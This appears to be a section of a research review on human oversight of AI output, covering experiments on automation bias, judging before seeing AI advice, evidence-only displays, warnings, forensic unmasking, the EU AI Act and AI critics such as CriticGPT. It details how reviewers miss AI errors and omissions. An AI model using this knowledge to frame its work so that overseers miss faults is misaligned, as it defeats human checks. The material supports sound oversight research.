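A company with enough engineers could run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign half of them to work from the agent's breakdowns for two months and the other half to write their own before seeing any code. Both groups would then review new changes without AI. Some changes would have faults in areas the agent usually leaves out, and others in areas it usually covers. If the first group missed more faults than the second only in the areas the agent leaves out, its members would have adopted the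 agent's framing. If they missed more of both kinds, they would have lost skill more generally. A second test after a month without the agent would show whether the difference lasts.

Suppose engineers who made their own breakdowns found 40% of the faults and the others found 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 350 judgements from each group, such as ten from each of 35 engineers per group. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one engineer's judgements tend to resemble each other.

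## Judging first, or seeing evidence without a verdict

An AI's answer cannot influence a judgement that the overseer recorded before seeing it. Some remedies therefore have the overseer judge first and see the AI's answer afterwards. Others show her the evidence the AI found but hide the AI's conclusion.

Neither judging first nor seeing evidence without a verdict fully protects an engineer's independence. If she takes the question from the agent, she can judge the code before reading the agent's verdict and still never think of invoicing. The agent's earlier verdicts may also influence her, as earlier verdicts influenced participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

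### Three ways to delay the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some people had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The rest used a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. There were three versions:

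- People decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Condition | Right, all pictures | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the wrong AI |
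|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When people were forced to think, their accuracy more than tripled on the pictures the AI got wrong, but they still did much worse on those than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so it must have fallen a little where the AI was right. By subtraction, they were right on about 67% of those pictures, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion at once.

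The three versions did not differ significantly, although people who decided first should have had the best protection because they already had an unaided answer. This suggests that many of them had the right answer and gave it up when they saw the AI's wrong one.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these versions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though both differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is more worrying for a company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction.

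### Experts who judge first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment at once reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who judged first were right slightly less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more often when it was wrong (66% against 62%). With so few radiologists, these two differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Judging first took no longer. It also made almost no difference for findings that need urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked hard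 for those whatever the AI showed.

The radiologists who judged first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them. A rough calculation suggests that this was too few. Their final diagnoses differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and they were wrong on about 10% of all findings, while the AI was wrong on 6%. Since a finding is either present or absent, one side must be right in every disagreement, and these figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements. The answer key was a majority vote of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the decisions not to change may have been justified. But the radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

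Experiments with doctors have given conflicting results on whether the AI's advice should come before or after the doctor's own diagnosis. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made the best diagnoses when the advice came after. They studied the case more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. A randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such advantage. Seventy clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4, and graders scored their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% without AI, though the difference between the first two could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored about nine points higher when the AI went first.

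The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so clinicians who saw its answer first may have done well simply by following it more closely. The trial's scores don't show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

In the trial, the clinicians' answers also influenced the AI's. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list contained all three of other clinicians' unaided diagnoses only 3% of the time. An engineer who tells her agent that she is worried about the checkout page and then asks for its own list of risks could also get back partly what she told it. The simplest way to prevent this is to have the AI write its answer before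 it receives hers.

### Do people change their minds when they should?

The radiologists seldom changed their minds, but the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did so more readily. They gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. They were estimating a quantity, so they could move part of the way toward the AI's estimate, whereas the radiologists had to keep a diagnosis or reverse it.

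How easily people can check the advice may matter too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* suggests that hints help people when checking the hints takes less effort than doubting their first answer. On questions about long stories, people seemed to reject correct suggestions because they had formed a strong opinion when they first read the story.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. In its last experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with an AI that was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct what happened next.

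| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that differed from the AI's | 338 | 192 |
| Changed to the AI's answer | 200 (59%) | 31 (16%) |

People switched answers far more often when the AI was right, so they could evidently tell good advice from bad. They still rejected about 40% of the corrections they needed. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly higher than the AI's but not significantly higher than that of people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

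The correction rate is less encouraging, because people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when they judged first. On the pairs the AI got wrong, they were right 74% of the time before seeing its answer and 62% afterwards, compared with 72% when people saw the answer from the start. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to cases in which people independently made the same mistake as the AI, and so got no message that it disagreed. Judging first does better when those cases are excluded, but excluding them removes difficult pairs from only one side of the comparison. Some people may simply have given up correct answers when told that the AI disagreed. In each condition, each person judged only three pairs that the AI got wrong, so the result needs repeating.

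The lack of an alert after a shared mistake is a problem in itself. If an engineer and the agent both forgot invoicing, software that alerted her only when their verdicts differed would not alert her.

Letting people decide when to consult the AI did not solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people asked for advice on 27% of pairs. They followed the advice more often than people who received it unasked, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Their overall accuracy was no better.

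### Keeping the first answer

If people give up correct answers after seeing an AI's, an organisation can still use those answers if it has recorded them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows how many correct answers can be lost. In the study, 150 people judged the guilt of three defendants from witness testimony. An AI also assessed the defendants and was wrong about the last one. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

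The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own. Only 43% gave the right answer at this point, not significantly more than the 34% of the other group at the same step. The wrong advice made more of them hesitate than it convinced. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt and ten ended up agreeing with the AI.

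On the two cases the AI got right, 63% of the people who had seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. An organisation that wants the most accurate final verdict may therefore prefer to show reviewers the AI's answer. If it also wants to know where the AI goes wrong, it should ask reviewers to judge first and store that verdict separately, because keeping only the final verdict loses most of the independent check.

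*Beyond AI advice* (2026) evaluates a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a person approves the final choice without the AI's influence. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, including medical diagnoses and deception detection, this did better than showing people the AI's advice. The size of the improvement depends on how well people can tell right advice from wrong and how inclined they are to follow advice at all.

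### How forensic scientists order the evidence

Forensic science has the most developed procedure for judging first. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in criminal investigations, reports that an official inquiry found circular reasoning had played a role. In this kind of circular reasoning, an examiner looks at the suspect's print and then finds the same features in a smudged print from the crime scene. According to the review, the FBI's laboratory responded by working in a more linear way.

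Linear sequential unmasking aims to prevent this. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the examiner works in a fixed order:

1. She examines the trace from the crime scene without seeing anything from the suspect.
2. She records its distinctive features.
3. She then sees the reference sample, such as the suspect's fingerprints, and compares the two.
4. She documents any change to her first analysis, and the procedure limits which changes she may make.

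An expanded version covers all the information the expert needs for the task. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert starts with the disputed document, and a pathologist with the body.

Under the procedure, examiners write down both a provisional verdict and the features they rely on, so anyone can later see which features changed after the suspect's sample arrived. Similarly, if an engineer notes that a test fails for foreign postcodes and later withdraws the objection, a reviewer could use a log to check whether she reran the test or just read the agent's explanation.

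There is good evidence that forensic experts need protection from bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also cites an experiment in which examiners often abandoned their own earlier fingerprint matches after receiving information that suggested the matches were wrong. These studies don't show that unmasking solves the problem. The case for the procedure rests mainly on its logic, so an organisation that copies it should measure whether its reviewers catch more errors.

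Overseers also face a difficulty that fingerprint examiners don't. A trace from a crime scene exists independently of the suspect, but the agent wrote the code the engineer examines, and perhaps its tests and comments too. The least biasing material she has is the original request and the program before the agent changed it.

### What happened when people saw only the evidence

An overseer who works alone also misses any useful evidence the AI has found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether people could see the AI's evidence without being influenced by the AI. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. Paid raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and specially trained raters supplied the answer key.

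An AI fact-checker did the same task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Using the majority verdict of human raters for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The routers that Shi and colleagues tested brought no such gain. In this study, the AI's confidence better predicted when it would be wrong.

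The researchers then tested different forms of help on the difficult sentences. They compared one group without help with nine groups that each saw a different selection from the AI's output. The selections drew on five kinds of material:

- Search results, meaning the AI's queries and the snippets they returned.
- Evidence, meaning word-for-word quotes the AI had selected, with links.
- Reasoning, which listed the claims in the sentence and explained how the quotes bore on them.
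- Verdicts on the claims and on the whole sentence.
- The AI's confidence in its overall verdict.

Only the combination of search results and selected quotes significantly improved accuracy. The table compares this evidence-only help with a fuller display. The last figure is an estimate based on the others because the paper does not state it.

| What raters saw | Right, all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
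|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

With the fuller display, raters gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, which left them little better off overall. With quotes alone, they gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

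Verdicts and explanations probably did worse because they passed on the AI's mistakes in reasoning. A quote can be accurate and useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. People who also read the AI's fluent argument can accept its conclusion instead of drawing their own from the quote. Buçinca and colleagues add that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without examining what it says. Si and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this account. People caught more of ChatGPT's errors when they read the Wikipedia passages than when they read its explanation of those passages.

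Confidence scores did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. On these sentences, the score was never above 62%, so raters had reason to treat the verdict as little better than a guess. Yet people who saw the verdict with its score did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Seeing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy in those cases, though not significantly. A bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work did not reduce over-reliance on the fuller display.

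The evidence-only display hid the AI's verdict and also part of its framing, because the list of claims was in the hidden reasoning. Raters had to decide for themselves what to check, although the search queries gave them some idea of what the AI had considered important. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of hiding the list of claims from that of hiding the verdict.

The finding that evidence did no harm calls for caution. Each group had about 72 people, who probably made fewer than 500 judgements on sentences the AI got wrong, so the study could have missed a loss of a few points. The researchers also sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, but its quotes may have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong. Misleading evidence could do more damage.

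The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more experience, they judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly without help. Quotes no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered it to 70.0%. This round is a better guide to people who oversee AI every day. It suggests that showing them evidence without a verdict is at least safe, though they may not need it, and that verdicts can make their judgments less accurate.

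Jain and colleagues reached their highest accuracy, 91.3%, by leaving high-confidence sentences to the AI and giving people the rest along with quotes. That experiment was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the two-point gain over unassisted raters may have come from practice.

### Choosing the evidence is also framing

Someone has to decide which quotes to show and in what order. An agent that gives the engineer code and test results without a summary or verdict can still leave out the invoicing program.

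In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a picture of a criminal with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more like the criminal's when it had a high similarity score, although the scores were random. Such a score influences people as a verdict would, even though it looks like evidence. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants in this part of the experiment identified one of them as the criminal. Showing three candidates may have already suggested that one of them was guilty.

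Withholding everything until the end also has drawbacks. In *It Depends on the Timing*, a chatbot gave teams facts they needed to develop a new product, in either the first or second half of their discussion. Teams that got the facts early made better decisions. A team that lacks an important fact may spend half its time on the wrong options.

### Writing the breakdown before seeing the AI's

A review procedure could combine these remedies and also protect the overseer's view of the question. For the online shop, it might work like this:

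1. The engineer reads the original request, but nothing the agent wrote about its work. She lists what the change could affect and what could go wrong.
2. She inspects the code and the raw test results, and records a provisional verdict on each item.
3. She opens the agent's breakdown, which the agent wrote without seeing hers, and adds anything she missed. She checks the items that appear on only one list first.
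4. She reads the agent's explanations and verdict last, and logs every change of mind with a reason.
5. The company keeps her first list and first verdicts, whatever she decides in the end.

Combining lists is easier than combining verdicts. When two verdicts conflict, the engineer has to give one up, and the experiments show that she may choose badly. With two lists, she can keep every item. Suppose she thinks of a given risk 60% of the time and the agent 80% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both will miss it 8% of the time. If the omissions correlate at 0.41, as human and AI errors did in Shi and colleagues' study, both will miss it about 16% of the time, only slightly less than the 20% the agent would miss alone. Her list is therefore useful only if it differs from the agent's, which is the reason to write it first.

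*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, from the University of New Hampshire, makes a related proposal for grading AI answers. Experts would first list the information a good answer must contain, and an AI would then look for it in large numbers of answers. It also warns that people who grade entirely alone get no support with a difficult task. It cites research by Shankar and colleagues in which people refined their criteria as they graded, partly because of the answers they happened to see. An engineer's first list will be incomplete for the same reason, so she should be free to add to it once she has read the code.

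Researchers have tested having people record a verdict before seeing the AI's, with mixed results, and Jain and colleagues have tested showing evidence without a verdict on one kind of task. None of these experiments tested the first step, in which the overseer writes her own breakdown. The nearest evidence is the 1988 study in which managers made smaller errors after extending a fault tree, but they started from somebody else's tree. A direct test would give the engineers who start from the agent's list the same extra ten minutes to read the code, because any advantage of writing a list first might otherwise come only from the added time.

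## Questions, warnings and training that make reviewers challenge the AI

A reviewer who has no time to write her own breakdown will start from the AI's, but she may still be able to question it. Researchers have tried to help by asking people about the AI's plan, showing them arguments on both sides, warning them about errors and letting them see the AI fail, all of which leave the AI's framing in view.

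### Asking what a plan takes for granted

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, so their experiment is closer to the engineer's situation than most. They had 214 people judge an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as finding the main themes in reviews of an app. For each task, people saw a plan, usually with six steps, and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps.

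People first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then chose at least one step of the plan and named an assumption the AI had made there. A second group chose the most important step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as over-reliance.

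Over-reliance was lowest among people who named assumptions and highest among those who answered the what-if question. This was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance. Its effect size (Cramér's V) was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which here means a gap of at most 19 percentage points. Asking both questions had no clear advantage, and neither question did measurably better than the "Proceed" button. The main results show only that naming assumptions worked better than the what-if question, which may have done some harm. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that naming assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

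A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main results. It reverses the order of the four groups, with accuracy at 33% for people who named assumptions, 42% for those who answered both questions, 52% for those who answered neither and 58% for those who answered the what-if question. It also shows higher accuracy on faulty plans than on sound ones, while the main results show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong judgements as right and vice versa.

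If so, the true figures would be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, and naming assumptions would beat having no question by 19 points. But that difference is significant in only one of two tests in the paper. A company could reasonably try the assumptions question, as long as it compares the results with those of reviewers who get no question.

The questions took people little effort. All four groups found the tasks about equally demanding, though people found naming assumptions slightly less demanding than answering both questions (effect size 0.12). People still rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone. According to the paper's abstract, people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the ratings did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred naming assumptions and four preferred the what-if question. A company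 choosing by user ratings would pick the combination, which took more effort for no clear benefit.

One interviewee had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The question about assumptions led them back to a specific step where the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source document.

Asking what a step assumes might also help people notice omissions. Suppose the agent's plan includes a step that lets customers choose an address on the checkout page. The engineer might say this step assumes that no other part of the shop needs to know which address the customer chose. She would then be close to thinking of invoicing, which the plan doesn't mention.

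In the experiment, however, people could pick an assumption from a list instead of writing their own, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written both the list and the plan. An agent that missed invoicing when it wrote the plan is unlikely to list it as an option, so the engineer should write her answer before she sees any suggestions. The experiment can't show how well the question helps people catch omissions, because only one of the three planted errors was a missing step and the researchers did not design the study to compare types of error.

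### Arguments for and against each answer

Psychologists have long asked people to imagine that the evidence pointed the other way. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. People tend to think the study that agrees with them is the better one. Telling participants to be as fair as possible did not change this, but it helped to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

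An engineer could do this with the agent's tests. If the agent had reported that the new address feature failed them, would she accept them as a proper trial or say they were too simple to prove anything? The exercise helps her judge evidence she already has, but it helps less with omissions, because a program that nobody tested has no result for her to reverse.

Software can also present the opposing case. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. For each post, they chose which provision of German criminal law it broke, such as the one on hate speech or the one on incitement to crime. A third worked alone, a third had an AI that recommended one provision and gave a short reason, and the rest saw the AI's arguments for and against the possible provisions,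 without a recommendation.

Each person with AI help saw two illegal posts, and the AI was wrong about one of them. For that post, the version with arguments on both sides gave the wrong provision the stronger case.

| | Recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

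The arguments raised accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people took about half a minute longer and their accuracy fell by about five points. This drop could be due to chance, but the true drop could also be larger.

If these figures hold, the better kind of help depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. People would be equally accurate overall with a recommendation or with arguments if the AI were wrong about 14% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, they would be right on about 85% of posts with a recommendation and 82% with arguments. A platform that wants as many correct reports as possible might then choose the recommendation, but one that wants people to catch the AI's errors should still choose the arguments.

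The arguments helped most when the AI's suggestion was nearly right, such as incitement for a post that was hate speech. They helped much less when the suggestion was irrelevant, since people with an ordinary recommendation were already much better at rejecting irrelevant suggestions than nearly right ones. This is encouraging because the chess experiments suggest that nearly right ideas are the hardest to abandon.

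Everyone in the experiment chose from the same list of provisions, though, so nobody had to think of one that was missing. The engineer could read excellent arguments for and against each item on the agent's list and still not think of invoicing. The accuracy tests also compare only the two groups with AI, so they don't show whether the arguments helped people catch errors better than they would have alone.

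People also had to explain their reports in writing, and those who had seen arguments on both sides wrote no better explanations than the other two groups. The reporting form asked everyone for legal elements and evidence, which may have hidden a difference. Sekwenz and colleagues think the arguments helped people choose a better answer without teaching them to argue for it. An overseer who has to persuade a manager to stop a release may need a good argument as well as the right answer.

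### Warning people about errors

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments, using the same kind of tissue samples as in their earlier work on carry-over. People first classified 60 samples with an AI, including ten with the critical mixture, which the AI always got wrong. They then classified 25 samples without the AI, including five with that mixture.

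In the first experiment, 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, learned that 80% were correct, or learned nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people, half read a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people, including a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table gives the share of critical samples people got wrong. The percentages for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

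| Experiment | What people were told | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
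| Third | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The two statements in the first experiment gave the same information, but only the one about wrong recommendations significantly reduced errors compared with no statement. This reduction appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, and the two statements did not differ significantly. The general warning worked well in the second experiment but barely changed what people did with the AI in the third. The reason is unclear, since the warning and the task were the same.

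There is better evidence that warnings reduce errors after people stop using the AI. In the third experiment, the difference between warned people (15% errors) and unwarned people (24%) was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning worked because unwarned people differed significantly from those who had never used the AI, whereas warned people did not. That argument is weak, because two differences of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. But in all three experiments, people who learned about errors later got fewer of the critical samples wrong than people who learned nothing, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points, and a rough pooling of the results makes chance an unlikely explanation.

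Warned people seem to have copied the AI's specific mistake less often, but the warnings may not have stopped them from adopting its line between sick and healthy. In the first two experiments, when samples were exactly half dark and half light, warned and unwarned people were about equally likely to classify them in the way the AI's error would suggest.

Reviewers who know how often an AI is wrong still have to find its mistakes, and in the first experiment this knowledge offered little protection. When the students estimated the AI's error rate afterwards, those who had learned nothing about its accuracy came closest, with an average guess of 22% against a true rate of 17%. Yet they had made the most errors during the experiment.

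The warnings did no noticeable harm on samples the AI got right, but the task was so easy that people could do it almost perfectly alone. On a hard task, a warned reviewer may have nothing better to rely on than the AI and could reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when a warning called it biased.

### Letting people see the AI fail

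Reviewers may check an AI more carefully if they have seen it make mistakes than if they have only been warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated control system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant data before accepting later diagnoses, but they still didn't check everything they should have.

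Later results are mixed. Vicente and Matute cite two studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less, but they also cite evidence that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use a good system. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on company reports, it made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

The kind of failure people see in training probably matters. When Skitka taught students in the flight simulator about both kinds of automation error, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Training an engineer with false statements from her agent could likewise teach her to check its statements but not to look for what it left out. Her employer could instead give her a practice change whose summary is true but doesn't mention the change's effect on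 invoicing, let her approve it, and then show her the incorrect invoices it produced.

Holding people responsible for the outcome may help with omissions too. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. Being accountable only for following the moving target did not help. Similarly, an engineer would be responsible for whether the shop still works after the change. If she is responsible only for reading every item in the agent's summary, she has little reason to look beyond it. Jovchevski and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether accountability reduces bias.

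### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's strengths and limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, which the law calls automation bias.

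These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). An online shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the engineer's employer would not have to follow Article 14 even then.

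The duty concerns what overseers are able to know and do, and sets no minimum for how many errors they catch. A provider might try to meet the part about automation bias by displaying a notice that the AI can be wrong. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a very similar notice barely changed how many errors people made while using the AI. A similar warning did not help the students given the incomplete fault tree.

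Even people who know that a particular system is unreliable may fail to act on that knowledge. During the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. They were deciding under extreme pressure, and general awareness of automation bias would hardly have given them more time or better information.

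Awareness is only a first step, but it is still useful, because a reviewer who thinks the AI is infallible has no reason to check it. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. Regulators could fill part of this gap by asking providers to plant errors, including omissions, in realistic cases. Providers would then report how many of the errors overseers caught with the provider's interface and how many they caught without the AI's output. A notice that changed nothing would show up as a low correction rate.

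### Building counter-reasons into the system

Jovchevski and colleagues want systems to prompt people to disagree. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the AI without looking at available evidence against it. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the AI anyway. In a flight simulation they cite, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, even though other instruments showed that it was not the one on fire. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake. The figures don't show how many pilots had looked at the instruments, so we can't tell how much of each form was involved.

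The paper treats the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as a moral problem of its own. A doctor who sees signs of cancer but discharges a patient because the AI called a growth harmless can justify her decision only by the AI's good record. The paper argues that this record is not enough when a life is at stake, because the doctor is there to weigh the reasons in this patient's case.

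One objection, from Collins's defence of following AI advice, is that patients may do better if a doctor defers to a more accurate AI. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that a doctor may reasonably follow a system that sometimes errs, as long as she has weighed the evidence herself and would trust the system less if its errors kept recurring. This doesn't settle which policy saves more patients, but it shows how deference weakens oversight, since a doctor who considers only the AI's track record adds no information about the patient.

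Two proposed tools are meant to make reviewers challenge the AI. A reflection machine asks the user questions, such as why the AI made a recommendation, what else could explain the facts and what it may have overlooked. A defeater is a built-in signal that gives a reason to doubt the AI. It can point to problems with the data behind a recommendation or present evidence for a different conclusion. If the AI diagnoses one disease, for instance, a defeater might show the doctor laboratory results that fit another disease better.

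A reflection machine could have the same blind spots as the system it questions. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller because the machine asks questions instead of stating facts that people might defer to. But they underestimate how much a question can frame a problem. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, most of the questions GPT-4 wrote about its own wrong answers were unlikely to help, and they could draw people's attention to the wrong place without stating anything false.

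The paper is a philosophical argument and does not test either tool. It acknowledges that some decisions don't allow time for reflection, and that people may come to answer the questions mechanically. It suggests unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the user has just written. It also warns that a person and a conversational AI may adapt to each other over months until the questions no longer challenge the person, which would matter most to people who oversee AI every day.

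Defeaters seem more promising for catching omissions if they don't depend on the agent's own account of its work. In the online shop, a simple search program could list every part of the code that reads a customer's address and mark those the agent neither changed nor tested. Invoicing would appear on that list even if the agent hadn't thought of it. The program would not find the legal duty to delete old addresses, because that duty need not appear anywhere in the code.

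Such a list would also contain many false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 changes are faulty, and the program flags eight of those and about 30 of the 90 sound ones. Only eight of its 38 warnings, or about one in five, would point to a real fault. An engineer who has just dismissed a dozen harmless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters would lead people to ignore them, and they expect the right number to vary by field.

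## Adding a second view: critics, debate, other models and fresh reviewers

A search program can catch the invoicing problem because it doesn't start from the agent's account of its own work. A second AI or person can also bring an outside view, and may notice faults that nobody thought to write a search for. This helps with framing only if the new reviewer looks at the work differently, which depends on what they know and what they read first.

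### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads a task and an answer, then writes down what is wrong with the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to list the flaws in summaries of long texts. Each summary answered a question about the text, such as where a story is set, and some contained a flaw the writer had deliberately hidden. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time by themselves and 45% when they could also see eight criticisms from a model.

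Raters with help made more criticisms, and about the same share of them were valid (71%, compared with 73% without help). Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Most of the model's criticisms pointed out something the summary had left out, which is encouraging because omissions are hard for overseers to notice. But the critic could compare the summary with the full text. A critic that can read the shop's whole program could find invoicing in much the same way. To find the legal duty to delete old addresses, it would have to think of a law that no file mentions.

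Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught many more of them than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT also invented more bugs than they did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

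These contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. A critic's list of faults is itself a framing, and the reviewer may treat it as complete. McAleese and Trębacz also acknowledge that people sometimes misjudged answers after reading about a bug the critic had invented, and that the work covered only errors that can be pointed to in one place. The invoicing fault is harder to point to because it arises from new code in one file and old code in another.

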